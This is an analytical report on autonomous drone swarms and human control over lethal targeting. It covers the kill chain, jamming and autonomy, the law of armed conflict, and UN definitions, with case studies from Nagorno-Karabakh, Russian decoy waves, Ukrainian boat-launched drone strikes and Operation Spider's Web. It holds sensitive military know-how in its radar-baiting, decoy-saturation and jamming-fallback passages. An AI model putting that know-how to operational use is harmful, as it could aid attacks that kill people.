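# Autonomous drone swarms in sensor denial and small-unit raids, and who decides to kill

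## What a drone swarm is and what human control of a weapon means

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that adjust their actions to one another. The vehicles can be aircraft or ground robots, though in most reported cases a person drives the ground robots remotely. Armed forces use groups of drones, coordinated or not, to raid targets far behind the front, to take or hold positions, and to blind enemy sensors. Blinding sensors, or sensor denial, means stopping radars, cameras or receivers from giving a usable picture. An attacker can destroy the sensor, jam it, deceive it, swamp it with more objects than its crew can sort, or make the crew switch it off. Some drones in such an attack are decoys, cheap craft that draw attention or fire away from the armed ones. Others are loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target.

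Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of an attack a machine should be allowed to decide. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given strike. The terms "swarm", "autonomous" and "control" each have several meanings, which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell how much a machine decided.

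### Swarms and mass attacks

In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones, including Shahed-136s, some 1,700 kilometres towards Israel. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, the crew loads a Shahed's route as a list of coordinates and a booster rocket launches it. After that the drone generally can't report back or receive a new course, though some of the Shaheds that Russia uses reportedly carry communication equipment. If the defenders shoot down the leading half, the other half continues on its programmed routes. This is a mass attack, in which many drones fly at once without coordinating. Its advantage is mostly that the drones are cheap. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile of similar range can cost upward of $1 million, so the price of one missile buys at least twenty drones, and each is a separate radar target that the defenders have to deal with.

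Each member of a swarm needs rules for responding to the others. The best-known set comes from computer graphics. In 1987 Craig Reynolds animated flocks of "boids" by having every simulated bird stay close to the others, avoid bumping into them and match their speed. A swarm used as a weapon must also divide up the work. In the US Air Force's Golden Horde trials of 2021, four small guided bombs dropped together exchanged data and divided the targets among themselves.

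Coordination between drones and autonomy in finding targets are separate properties. Scientific American, which calls the Iranian salvo a rudimentary swarm, conflates them by saying that a group becomes more than a mass launch once its drones can find targets without continuous human steering. A drone that recognises a bomber unaided but does not coordinate with the drone beside it is autonomous but not part of a swarm. If a dozen aircraft space themselves automatically while a person picks every target, they are a swarm with hardly any autonomy over the use of force.

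Two accounts of Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's raid on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, differ on how autonomous the drones were. Neither describes the drones coordinating with one another, so on either account the raid was not a swarm. Burak Oktenli writes in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that each drone reportedly had its own pilot. Scientific American also describes remote pilots, but adds that onboard software took over if the signal lagged or failed.

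The military idea of swarming began with troops. Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study for the research organisation RAND, proposed breaking forces into many small, dispersed, networked units, with platoon-like "pods" joined in company-like "clusters". These would strike from all directions in repeated pulses of force or fire, from close in and from a distance. The study's definition, which Spinuzzi (2005) quotes in *Reading :: Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, makes encirclement optional. It defines swarming by the pattern of the attack, whereas an engineer looks for communication between the machines. Swarming depends on robust information flows far more than traditional approaches to battle do, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt considered securing those flows necessary for success. The same condition applies to drones, which become only a mass attack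 if they can no longer communicate with one another.

### The steps of an attack

"Kill chain" is a military term for the sequence of actions that ends in a strike. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, describes how the American military added autonomy to the chain one function at a time, in tracking objects, pointing them out to an operator, timing the shot and homing in. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses a common six-part version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For a single drone, it is more convenient to divide the chain into navigation, detection, identification, selection, approval and terminal guidance.

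Existing weapons show that designers can automate these functions one at a time. The Phalanx is a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it runs from search to firing without operator input during the engagement. "Fire and forget" missiles, discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), use autonomous functions to reach a target that a person has identified.

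| Step | What has to happen | A weapon in which software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The weapon reaches the area | Shahed-136, on a route loaded before launch |
| Detection | A sensor registers an object | Phalanx, searching the sky by radar |
| Identification | A person or a program works out what the object is | Spider's Web drones, with software trained on images of bombers (on Scientific American's account) |
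| Selection | A person or a program settles which object to attack | Golden Horde bombs, dividing targets among themselves |
| Approval | A person authorises the attack | None; a designer can only leave the step out, as in the Phalanx's automatic cycle |
| Terminal guidance | The weapon steers the last stretch | "Fire and forget" missiles |

Knowing that a drone "uses AI" is of little use without knowing at which step. Lundgren and Wood are much less worried about a machine that tracks an object a person has already identified than about one that finds the object itself and then hands the tracking over to a person. In the second case, the machine has already judged what the object is before the person takes over.

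Selection is the hardest of the six to define. Sari argues that it happens in stages rather than in a single act of choice. In NATO doctrine, staff narrow a pool of candidates by military and legal criteria until they approve some of them for attack. An autonomous weapon enters late in that process. The usual assumption is that an operator sets the weapon to look for vehicles of a certain kind and the weapon finds one, rather than drawing up its own target list. Much of the argument over definitions is about whether selecting the target means choosing the category, as the operator did, or choosing the particular vehicle, as the weapon did.

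### One drone under three kinds of control

A loitering munition flies by itself to a stretch of countryside to find a mobile air-defence radar. Its camera registers a vehicle, and its software rates the vehicle as a probable radar. Up to this point, the process is the same at every level of human control.

Under human approval (a person "in the loop"), the drone sends its picture to an operator, who compares it with what she knows of the area and either authorises or refuses the attack. The drone does not attack unless she authorises it. Once she has, terminal guidance may steer it the rest of the way to the target. The effectiveness of this control depends on the quality of the picture, the time she has, and whether she resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately.

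Under human supervision ("on the loop"), the drone signals that it is about to attack and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. An operator who looks away for twenty seconds may lose the chance to call off a mistake, rather than lose a target as she might if the drone needed her approval to attack.

With a fully autonomous weapon ("out of the loop"), the operator sets the search area and the target description, activates the drone, and has no further say over the individual attack. According to Anews, the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where. People have still decided a great deal, including the area, the hour and the target description, but they have not decided whether to attack a particular vehicle.

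*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between the last two levels, "on the loop" and "out of the loop", as a matter of degree. For example, it classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch the gun off. It also says that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome may permit human control while operating far too fast for anyone to monitor and react. Supervision is therefore effective only if the supervisor can see what the weapon is about to do, has time to think about it, and has a stop command that works. Many governments and campaigners want a broader standard, "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon attacks, but they disagree about what would satisfy it.

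### What jamming does to control

A remotely flown drone depends on a radio link that carries its camera picture to the operator and the operator's commands back. Jamming overwhelms that link with radio noise, often across a whole area instead of against a single aircraft. Lundgren and Wood describe its aim as undermining a system's ability to navigate or communicate, which can leave the machine undamaged. When the link fails, the operator loses the picture she needs to judge the target and the ability to stop the attack.

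The designer has to decide in advance what the drone does when it is jammed. It can circle and wait, fly home, crash, or carry on. The first three let the defender succeed with only a jammer. A drone that carries on is useful only if it can navigate, recognise its target and steer the final approach unaided. Oktenli cites analysts at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum who have documented how electronic warfare has steadily pushed drones in Ukraine towards onboard autonomy.

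The degree of human control depends on when the link fails. If the operator approved a particular vehicle as the target before the link failed, the drone is carrying out her decision, although she can no longer call it off if a family car pulls up alongside. If the link failed before she approved anything and the drone attacks anyway, the attack is fully autonomous. A drone can therefore pass from one level of control to another mid-flight without anyone choosing it at the time. Scientific American's account of Spider's Web is consistent with both cases and does not give the number of drones, if any, that struck on their own.

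### How a group reaches a decision

Designers of a system with several drones must also choose a rule for turning the drones' separate readings into one action. Oktenli distinguishes three such rules and relates each to who is accountable for the result.

In the first model, a small group attacks only when every member's own threshold for a valid target is met. He places Ukraine's small drone teams early in the war close to this model and finds responsibility easy to trace because the human confirmations are explicit and recorded. In the second, a large operation succeeds if enough members arrive, and the planners accept the loss of the others. Responsibility spreads across the whole group, and no single drone's record can show whether the operation was lawful. In the third, a leader decides and the rest follow. He cites analysts' descriptions of Russian long-range strike packages as an example.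 The decision is easy to locate, but anyone who deceives the leader deceives all the followers.

The chance of a mistaken attack can depend heavily on which rule the swarm uses. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five drones watch a street and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a certain bus for an army lorry. If all five must agree, the chance that they attack the bus is one in 100,000. If each acts on its own reading, as the second pattern allows, the chance that at least one attacks is about 41 per cent. If a leader decides, the chance is one in ten, and all five attack if the leader is mistaken. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because drones that run the same software and see the bus from the same side will tend to make the same mistake. If they always err together, the chance is one in ten under all three rules.

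Oktenli's scheme is an analyst's sorting of other people's descriptions, and it needs some care. The first pattern is traceable in his example because people did the confirming. Five programs that each clear a numerical threshold satisfy the same rule with no person anywhere. His second pattern describes how an operation succeeds more than how it decides: a raid with one pilot per drone can tolerate heavy losses and still leave a human decision behind every strike. His main claim survives both objections. The place of the human decision is fixed when engineers and commanders choose the rule, and a commander cannot afterwards find a decision that the design never required. (Lawyers call the worry that nobody may then be answerable the responsibility gap.)

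### What the law asks of the person who attacks

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons had provisional consensus on this point in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Three of these duties come up often.

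Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. A drone operator may strike an army lorry but not the baker's van parked behind it. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, who can look much like soldiers who are still fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

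Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A radar alone in a field raises no difficulty, but if the same radar stands against the wall of a crowded block of flats, a commander may have to leave it alone or find another way to deal with it.

Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking that the target is what the attacker believes it to be. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. An attacker relying on outdated information would hit a civilian bus. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status seldom changes within a few hours. Drones that hunt radars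 are thus among the easier cases for distinction, but proportionality is no easier to judge for them, because it depends on who is near the target.

The duty to verify a target is hard to meet with a weapon that looks for its own target. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to complete verification before launch. He objects that the duty applies to the actual object under attack, and when a weapon is set to find any vehicle of a given type, nobody knows at launch which vehicle that will be. In his view, the operator therefore cannot fully meet the duty when activating the weapon. Proportionality is also hard to assess, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target that has not yet been found. A partial remedy is to limit the weapon's area, duration and target types tightly enough that the operator can foresee what it might strike. The expert group's draft lists limits of this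 kind.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon, from the United States Department of Defense, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The ICRC's wording is close to this, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. All three definitions would cover the loitering munition that hunts radars without anyone approving the strike, but would exclude a drone whose pilot picks the vehicle and leaves only the final approach to software. American usage calls that drone "semi-autonomous", a word that *Warfare* applies to weapons under human supervision.

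Lundgren and Wood call this family of definitions the "standard" view and complain that it is too broad. It covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's own emissions) and even landmines, so by this view armies have had autonomous weapons for decades. Lundgren and Wood contrast this with a "demanding" view. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Very few systems could have met that test, and the radar hunter would certainly have failed it. Britain has since softened the wording. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon could not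 pass legal review, so the definition would settle the argument about legality in advance.

The UN expert group spent much of its time debating whether its description of these weapons should include the verb "identify". Its September 2025 draft referred only to systems that "select and engage" a target. The dispute is recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks. The Chair had put "identify" back by January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Requiring a weapon to identify targets as well as select and engage them narrows the class, so a weapon that selects and fires by itself after a person has identified the target could fall outside it.

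The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its Chair told the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* at a preparatory meeting. An automatic United Nations transcript records his explanation of the agreed wording. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The wording distinguishes a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning an attack, such as one formation they have identified, from a category of targets. A weapon that is given a category and selects which members to attack itself remains within the definition. Lundgren and Wood find this text too broad as well, because debris from a weapon built only to destroy equipment can also kill. The definition is not yet binding. In November 2026 states gave themselves two years to draft an instrument but did not commit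 to a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

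## Drones against air-defence radars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Armed forces send drones against air-defence radars because aircraft, missiles and other drones can follow once a battery has lost its radar.

A radar transmits radio pulses and works out an aircraft's position from the echoes. Anyone with a suitable receiver can use the same pulses to locate the radar. This is easier than detecting the aircraft, because the pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way out and the echo weakens by the same rule on its way back. At twice the distance, the receiver picks up a quarter of the signal, but the radar picks up only a sixteenth of the echo. A radar therefore cannot detect anything without giving away its position. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) write in *Countering the Swarm*, a CNAS study of American drone defences, that existing air-defence radars suit fast, high-flying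 jets and have trouble with small, slow drones. A crew that switches on an expensive radar to find a cheap drone risks losing the radar, and may still detect the drone late.

Attackers have four main ways of exploiting this. Destroying a radar removes it for good and leaves a wreck that outsiders can photograph. Jamming hides the echoes only until the jammer stops, and it leaves nothing to photograph. Deception leaves the radar working normally but leads the crew to misread the display, for instance by mistaking an unmanned biplane for an attacking aircraft. Saturation can work even when the crew knows that many of the objects are harmless, because the crew has too little time or too few missiles to deal with them all.

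### Azerbaijan's campaign of 2020

From 27 September 2020, Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, an enclave inside Azerbaijan with an Armenian population. Armenia's air defences were numerous but old. Grasser's *RETEX*, a history of the air war based on open sources, counts about forty Osa systems with a range of nine kilometres, four newer Tors and six batteries of long-range S-300s. *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Azerbaijan's Turkish-made TB2 armed drones flew too high for most of the Soviet-era systems to reach.

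Azerbaijan began with sites it had located before the war. To find others, it converted An-2s, Soviet-era propeller biplanes, to remote control and flew them over the Armenian lines. Rubin (2020) writes in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* that batteries gave away their positions when they locked their radars onto the biplanes. TB2s with glide bombs, or Israeli Harop loitering munitions, then destroyed them. Grasser writes that the batteries opened fire, but he doesn't know how Azerbaijan located them. He suggests it may have used its Israeli counter-battery radars, which can trace a missile back to its launcher. If so, keeping radar transmissions short would not have protected the crews much. Azerbaijan tried the ruse twice, eight days apart, and it worked both times.

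The TB2s seem to have stayed out of central Karabakh until about 8 October, while an S-300 battery and an older Kub battery south of Stepanakert, the enclave's capital, still covered it. Harops then knocked out both batteries. Azerbaijan next attacked S-300 sites inside Armenia one by one. Grasser writes that several Harops struck Kaghnut on 15 October and hit only unmanned equipment, but T-Intelligence's *Azerbaijan Adds Armenian S-300 to Kill List* (2020) describes video from Kaghnut that Azerbaijan had already released on 10 October, in which one radar is still turning as the attack comes in. At Syunik, a TB2, probably unarmed to make it harder to detect, guided long-range rocket artillery onto the battery and filmed the result. Grasser writes that every fixed air-defence site covering Karabakh was out of service by 19 October, although he also describes Kaghnut as technically operational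 after the attack on it.

Azerbaijan lost aircraft in the campaign. The Israeli analyst Yair Ramati writes that suppressing Armenia's mobile defences took at least four days and involved significant losses. The campaign also took drones away from other work. On the first day, mines and anti-tank missiles stopped an Azerbaijani column in the south. The column got no air support because the TB2 operators were busy destroying three air-defence vehicles eight kilometres away.

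The best count of Armenian losses comes from Oryx, a blog whose contributors go through the footage that both sides release. Janovsky, Mitzer and colleagues (2020) list a vehicle only if a photograph or video documents its loss, and they exclude the An-2 "bait" from the totals. Rubin gives their tally as 26 air-defence systems and 14 radars. This is a minimum, because it leaves out losses that nobody recorded. The tally is less useful for judging how often the drones succeeded, because Azerbaijan chose which clips to publish and had no reason to publish its misses. Rubin compares the 26 with an estimated 40 mobile systems before the war and concludes that barely a third survived. That fraction is doubtful, because Grasser counts about forty Osas alone. Azerbaijan's president claimed the destruction of seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and a radar, though CSIS acknowledges that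 he may have exaggerated.

It is still unclear whether Azerbaijan also jammed the radars. In several videos the antennas are still turning at the moment of impact, and Rubin infers that electronic warfare may have blinded them. When he wrote, within weeks of the ceasefire, Azerbaijan had not admitted to any jamming. Gustav Gressel, an analyst quoted by USC Dornsife, has a simpler explanation. Armenia's larger systems date from the 1980s, and their radars detect fast fighters but filter out small, slow drones. The systems also could not combine echoes from several radars into one picture. The antennas would keep turning in either case, so the videos can't settle the question. Gressel's explanation does not assume any secret equipment and fits most of what Armenia owned. It fits the newer Tors less well, but Armenia had only four of them.

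There was certainly jamming on the Armenian side. CSIS reports that a Russian-supplied system disrupted Azerbaijan's drone operations, though only for four days.

Azerbaijan was also lucky in its opponent and the weather. Rubin notes that skies stayed mostly clear until the last week and that Armenia never sent up its modern fighters. The Moscow Times (2020) carried a warning against generalising from the war to Russia or China, which have integrated air defences and automated command systems.

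### Decoys in Russia's mass attacks

Azerbaijan's biplanes worked because crews took them for a threat, but Russia's decoys work even against crews that know most of the facts about them. In August 2024 Russia began launching cheap Gerbera and Parodiya drones deep into Ukraine alongside its Shaheds, according to Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, told the Associated Press that each one is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. His crews cannot identify the object in flight, so they have to jam it or shoot it down. These are mass attacks rather than swarms, since nothing in the accounts suggests that the drones coordinate.

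In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, classes 3,065 of them as strike drones, which leaves about 40 per cent as decoys. Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), using Ukrainian Air Force reports, puts the decoys at 38 per cent. By its count, Ukraine intercepted 81 per cent of all the drones and missed 987. The published totals do not show how many of those 987 were armed, but if decoys and strike drones got through at the same rate, roughly 590 were.

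Drone numbers have since grown. Militarnyi's *Russia Launches Over 1,400 Drones Against Ukraine in One Day* reports Ukrainian Air Force figures for an attack in May 2026 that included decoys. The analyst Clément Molin, whose work is the basis of Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026), estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the drones that month were decoys. He also reports that Russia puts reconnaissance equipment on some drones, which helps it pinpoint Ukrainian radars. If so, a single wave can use up interceptors and find the radars that direct them, much as the An-2s exposed Armenian batteries.

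### A worked example of saturation

In an invented example, twelve drones approach, three of them armed. The defender has eight interceptors, each of which can fire once, at one drone, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

If all twelve look alike, the defender can do no better than fire one interceptor at each of eight drones. On average this destroys 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 of them, so 5.6 get through. A quarter of the drones are armed, so on average 1.4 armed drones get through.

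If the defender can tell which three drones are armed, it ignores the other nine and fires three interceptors at each of two armed drones and two at the third. A drone survives three shots with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and two shots with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The average number of armed drones that get through is therefore 0.008 + 0.008 + 0.04 = 0.056.

| | Defender cannot tell them apart | Defender can tell them apart |
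|---|---|---|
| Interceptors fired | One at each of eight drones | Three, three and two at the armed drones |
| All drones that get through, on average | 5.6 | 9.06 |
| Armed drones that get through, on average | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Chance that at least one armed drone gets through | 87% | 5.5% |

More drones get through in the second case, but the defender is far safer, so interception rates that count every drone alike can mislead. If the defender couldn't tell the drones apart, it would need 32 interceptors instead of eight to get the same protection.

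The example assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently, that there is time to fire all eight, and that the defender commits them without waiting to see which ones hit. It also assumes that sorting is perfect, that no drone attacks the defender's own radar, and that decoys are harmless. The assumption about decoys is false in Ukraine. In Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, Ihnat warns that Gerberas can carry explosives, so a crew that could recognise them could not simply let them pass. The proportion of decoys matters too. If seven of the twelve drones were armed, which is closer to the Ukrainian mix, sorting would cut the number of armed drones getting through from about 3.3 to 1.2, still a large gain but much smaller than in the original example.

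### Small drones from uncrewed boats

Ukraine has attacked Russian radars directly with small drones, mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera. Their range is short, so Ukraine carries them towards the coast on uncrewed boats. Euromaidan Press' *Historic first* reports the first known case, in January 2025, in which the Ukrainian Navy claimed to have destroyed or damaged two Pantsir and one Osa air-defence systems within 24 hours. A Russian source placed the strike about 70 kilometres behind Russian lines, far beyond the normal range of such drones, but the Navy did not confirm the details.

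Two months later Ukraine's military intelligence directorate released a video of drones flying into nearly two dozen targets in Crimea, most of them radars and air-defence systems. The video shows no boats, but The War Zone's *Ukraine Launches FPV Drone Attack On Russia's Air Defenses In Crimea* (2025) describes them as the most likely launch point because Crimea is so far from the front, and describes launches by partisans on land as less likely. In July, according to Kyiv Post (2025), the Defence Ministry claimed that heavier bomber drones launched from boats had destroyed three Nebo-M radars overnight.

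According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia had begun hiding its equipment in Crimea inside domes by August. The War Zone's *Uncrewed Boats Launch FPV Drone Strike On Key Russian Radars* (2025) describes footage in which several drones hit the same dome, some to puncture it and others to reach the radar inside. Missiles explode near the incoming drones, but at least some fail to stop them. One dome burns, but the video does not show what happened to the other radars.

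Evidence of destroyed radars is weaker for Ukraine than for Karabakh, partly because an FPV drone's camera is destroyed with the drone, so the video ends before it can show any damage. In Karabakh, a TB2 could stay overhead and film the wreck, and Oryx could count it. Nearly all the claims about boat-launched strikes come from Ukrainian authorities, and The War Zone could not independently confirm the outcome of the March attacks. There is fairly good evidence that Ukraine has reached radars deep behind the front with small drones, but the number it destroyed is not well established.

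The War Zone infers from the choice of targets that Ukraine attacks radars in Crimea to open routes for cruise missiles and long-range drones. An operation on 28 November 2025 provides clearer evidence. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Forces Launch Combined Strike in Crimea* (2025), citing the Navy, reports that FPV drones first struck air defences and attack drones then hit drone depots at the Saky airfield. This sequence fits sensor denial, although nobody outside Ukraine's forces has shown that the second wave depended on the first.

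### How defenders respond

Cheaper interceptors are the most direct answer to saturation. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, a short-range missile costs $450,000 to $1 million, and a laser-guided rocket costs under $40,000. The US Navy fired more than $1 billion worth of interceptors in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen attacked shipping with drones and missiles. Ukraine uses gun trucks against Shaheds first and saves its Patriot missiles for any that get past or for harder targets. It has also developed drones that ram other drones. *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*, a trade article in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that some Ukrainian interceptors cost no more than the drones they destroy, while supposedly affordable American ones often cost many times more.

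Ukraine's record is encouraging, with some reservations. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81% in December"* quotes the KAS monitor, which found that interception of long-range drones fell from 98 per cent in February 2025 to as low as 80 per cent in October. By June 2026, KAS (2026) found that interception was improving faster than Russian launches were growing, so fewer drones got through in total. It particularly credits new drone defences, which Ukraine had deployed more widely since the autumn. But Russian targeting and other factors also changed over those months, and a monthly average can't isolate the interceptors' contribution.

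Passive sensors address the radar's dilemma because they detect targets without transmitting. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe a Ukrainian network of microphones on mobile-phone towers that picks up the sound of a Shahed's engine and directs gun teams towards the drone. Troops on both sides carry receivers that detect the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Each type of sensor has serious weaknesses. Microphones have a short range and suffer from background noise, cameras work poorly in fog and rain, and radio receivers cannot detect a drone that flies a stored route without transmitting. Passive sensors also tend to locate targets less precisely than radar. At present they are best used to give the first warning, so that the crew can switch on its radar later and for less time.

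A battery can also move after it fires. In the study's planning exercise, American teams did this repeatedly with vehicle-mounted defences, but Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that the radars could relocate as fast as a future drone war would require. Late in the Karabakh war, Armenia moved its few remaining systems from one area to another, and they could not defend themselves on the road. A TB2 followed one of the modern Tors for a long time and attacked it around 9 November, while it was sheltering in a house west of Stepanakert.

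High-power microwave weapons disable electronics with pulses of energy. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the only technology that can stop a large swarm of small drones at once, whereas a gun, missile or laser deals with one drone at a time. Their range is only a few kilometres, so an airbase would need several, and if one fails there is no time for a second attempt. The pulses can also damage friendly electronics, and China may harden some of its drones against them. Like radars, microwave weapons are exposed to missiles that home in on their emissions.

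The evidence for microwave weapons is much thinner than the evidence for guns or interceptor drones. No microwave weapon had entered full-scale production when the study appeared in September 2025, and the study criticised the Pentagon for testing prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones. Its findings about large swarms come mostly from a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war over Taiwan. Three teams of planners defended American forces against scripted Chinese attacks, the largest with about 220 small drones. Defences that engaged drones one at a time risked running out of interceptors or failing to re-aim in time. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in equipment, but it cannot measure how many drones a real defence would stop. In February 2026 Pettyjohn and Campbell still saw gaps in detection, response time and affordable interception, according to Small Wars Journal's *America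 Isn't Ready for a Drone War* (2026).

### Who chose the targets

In the accounts that describe the choice of a target in any detail, a person made it. The clearest case from Karabakh is an attack on a car, not a radar. On 26 October 2020 a TB2 operator was following a line of Armenian lorries when a car overtook them at speed. It was a type that officials usually used, and the operator attacked it. The passenger, the enclave's defence minister, got out of the burning car. Grasser concludes from the video that the operator chose the car on the spot and on his own initiative.

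In one attack in Crimea in March 2025, boats carried the drones to the target area and pilots elsewhere then took over to identify the targets, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Naval Drone Carriers Strike Russian Air Defense Systems* (2025). The War Zone's *Ukraine's Uncrewed Surface Vessels Are Now Launching Bomber Drones To Attack Crimea* (2025) notes that bomber drones keep their connection better than FPV drones because they do not have to dive to the ground. The pilot of an FPV drone is most likely to lose the link in the last seconds, when terminal guidance would help. The reports don't establish whether Ukraine's boat-launched drones had it.

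Russia's Shahed drones show that saturating air defences takes little autonomy. They only fly preset routes, and a decoy works just by appearing on a radar screen.

The main uncertainty is whether human operators chose the Harops' targets and steered their dives. Rubin writes that all armed drones rely on links to human operators, and Azerbaijan published video from Harops as they dived, so someone was evidently receiving the picture. This is consistent with operator control but does not prove it. Grasser writes that Azerbaijan also had Harpys, older Israeli munitions that home in on radar emissions without an operator picking the target. He attributes the strikes on the S-300 sites to Harops, except for the rocket strike at Syunik.

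Even if some Harops did select their own targets, those targets were radars and launchers, and none of the methods in these campaigns required software to pick out people. The attacks still killed people, including specialist operators at the S-300 site near Stepanakert. In the August 2025 footage from Crimea, a soldier walks beside a radar until he notices the drone and runs. Software that recognises only the radar does not take people near it into account.

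Both jamming and detection create pressure towards autonomy in these campaigns, because an attacker's radio link to a drone can be jammed or picked up by passive receivers. A drone that can do without the link avoids both problems. A transmitting radar is comparatively easy for such a drone to find, because the radar's signal helps to identify it. Once the crew switches the radar off, the drone has to recognise a vehicle by its appearance, perhaps under camouflage or inside a dome, and the risk of attacking the wrong object rises.

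## Drone raids launched from inside Russia and Iran in June 2025

Ukraine carried its small drones on boats off Crimea because their range was short. In June 2025 Ukraine and then Israel launched drones from inside the countries they were attacking. On 1 June Ukrainian drones flew out of lorries parked near Russian bomber bases. Twelve days later, teams working for Israel fired drones and missiles at air defences and missile launchers in Iran as Israeli jets began bombing.

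### How Ukraine reached the bombers

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) started preparing Operation Spider's Web in November 2023. Vasyl Maliuk, then its head, said in an account published by Stars and Stripes (2025) that the aim was to destroy the aircraft that launched missiles at Ukrainian cities. According to the SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, its agents set up a haulage company in Chelyabinsk, near an office of Russia's security service, and bought five lorries. They hid 150 first-person-view drones in wooden cabins and hired drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The agents left Russia before the drivers set off for the airfields.

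On the day of the attack, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. They attacked four bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that the drones flew such a short distance that they passed the air defences before the crews could react. An attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Far East, failed because the munitions exploded on the way, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes.

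### What the drones destroyed

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claims that its drones hit 41 aircraft, but Ukrainian statements differ on how many the drones destroyed. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, the agency says "most" of the 41 are beyond repair, while in its statement about the "unique symbiosis" it counts all 41 as destroyed. Ukrainian security officials quoted by Stars and Stripes said 12 were destroyed.

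Janes also counted 12 by matching videos of the attack to satellite images from before and after. The table compares these findings with the number of bombers Janes had listed in Russian service before the raid.

| Aircraft | In service before | Destroyed | Damaged | Possibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-95MS bomber | 55 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Tu-22M3 bomber | 58 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tu-160 bomber | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
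| A-50 radar aircraft | Fewer than 10 (CSIS) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An-12 transport | Not given | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Other counts of the destroyed aircraft are close to this. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web* reports 13, based on satellite images of Belaya and Olenya. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 from satellite images, and up to 23 if drone footage is included. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), a senior NATO official estimated that 40 aircraft were damaged, 10 to 13 of them destroyed, though the figure of 40 may repeat Ukraine's. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have repelled every strike but acknowledged that several aircraft had caught fire, according to TRT World's *Over 40 Russian strategic bomber jets hit in ‘large-scale' Ukrainian attack*.

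There is good evidence that Ukraine destroyed about a dozen aircraft, but much weaker evidence that it hit 41. The larger figure could still be right, because satellite images may not show damage as small as a hole in a fuel tank. Stars and Stripes also notes that cloud hid some of the damage at first and that Russia may have cleared away wreckage.

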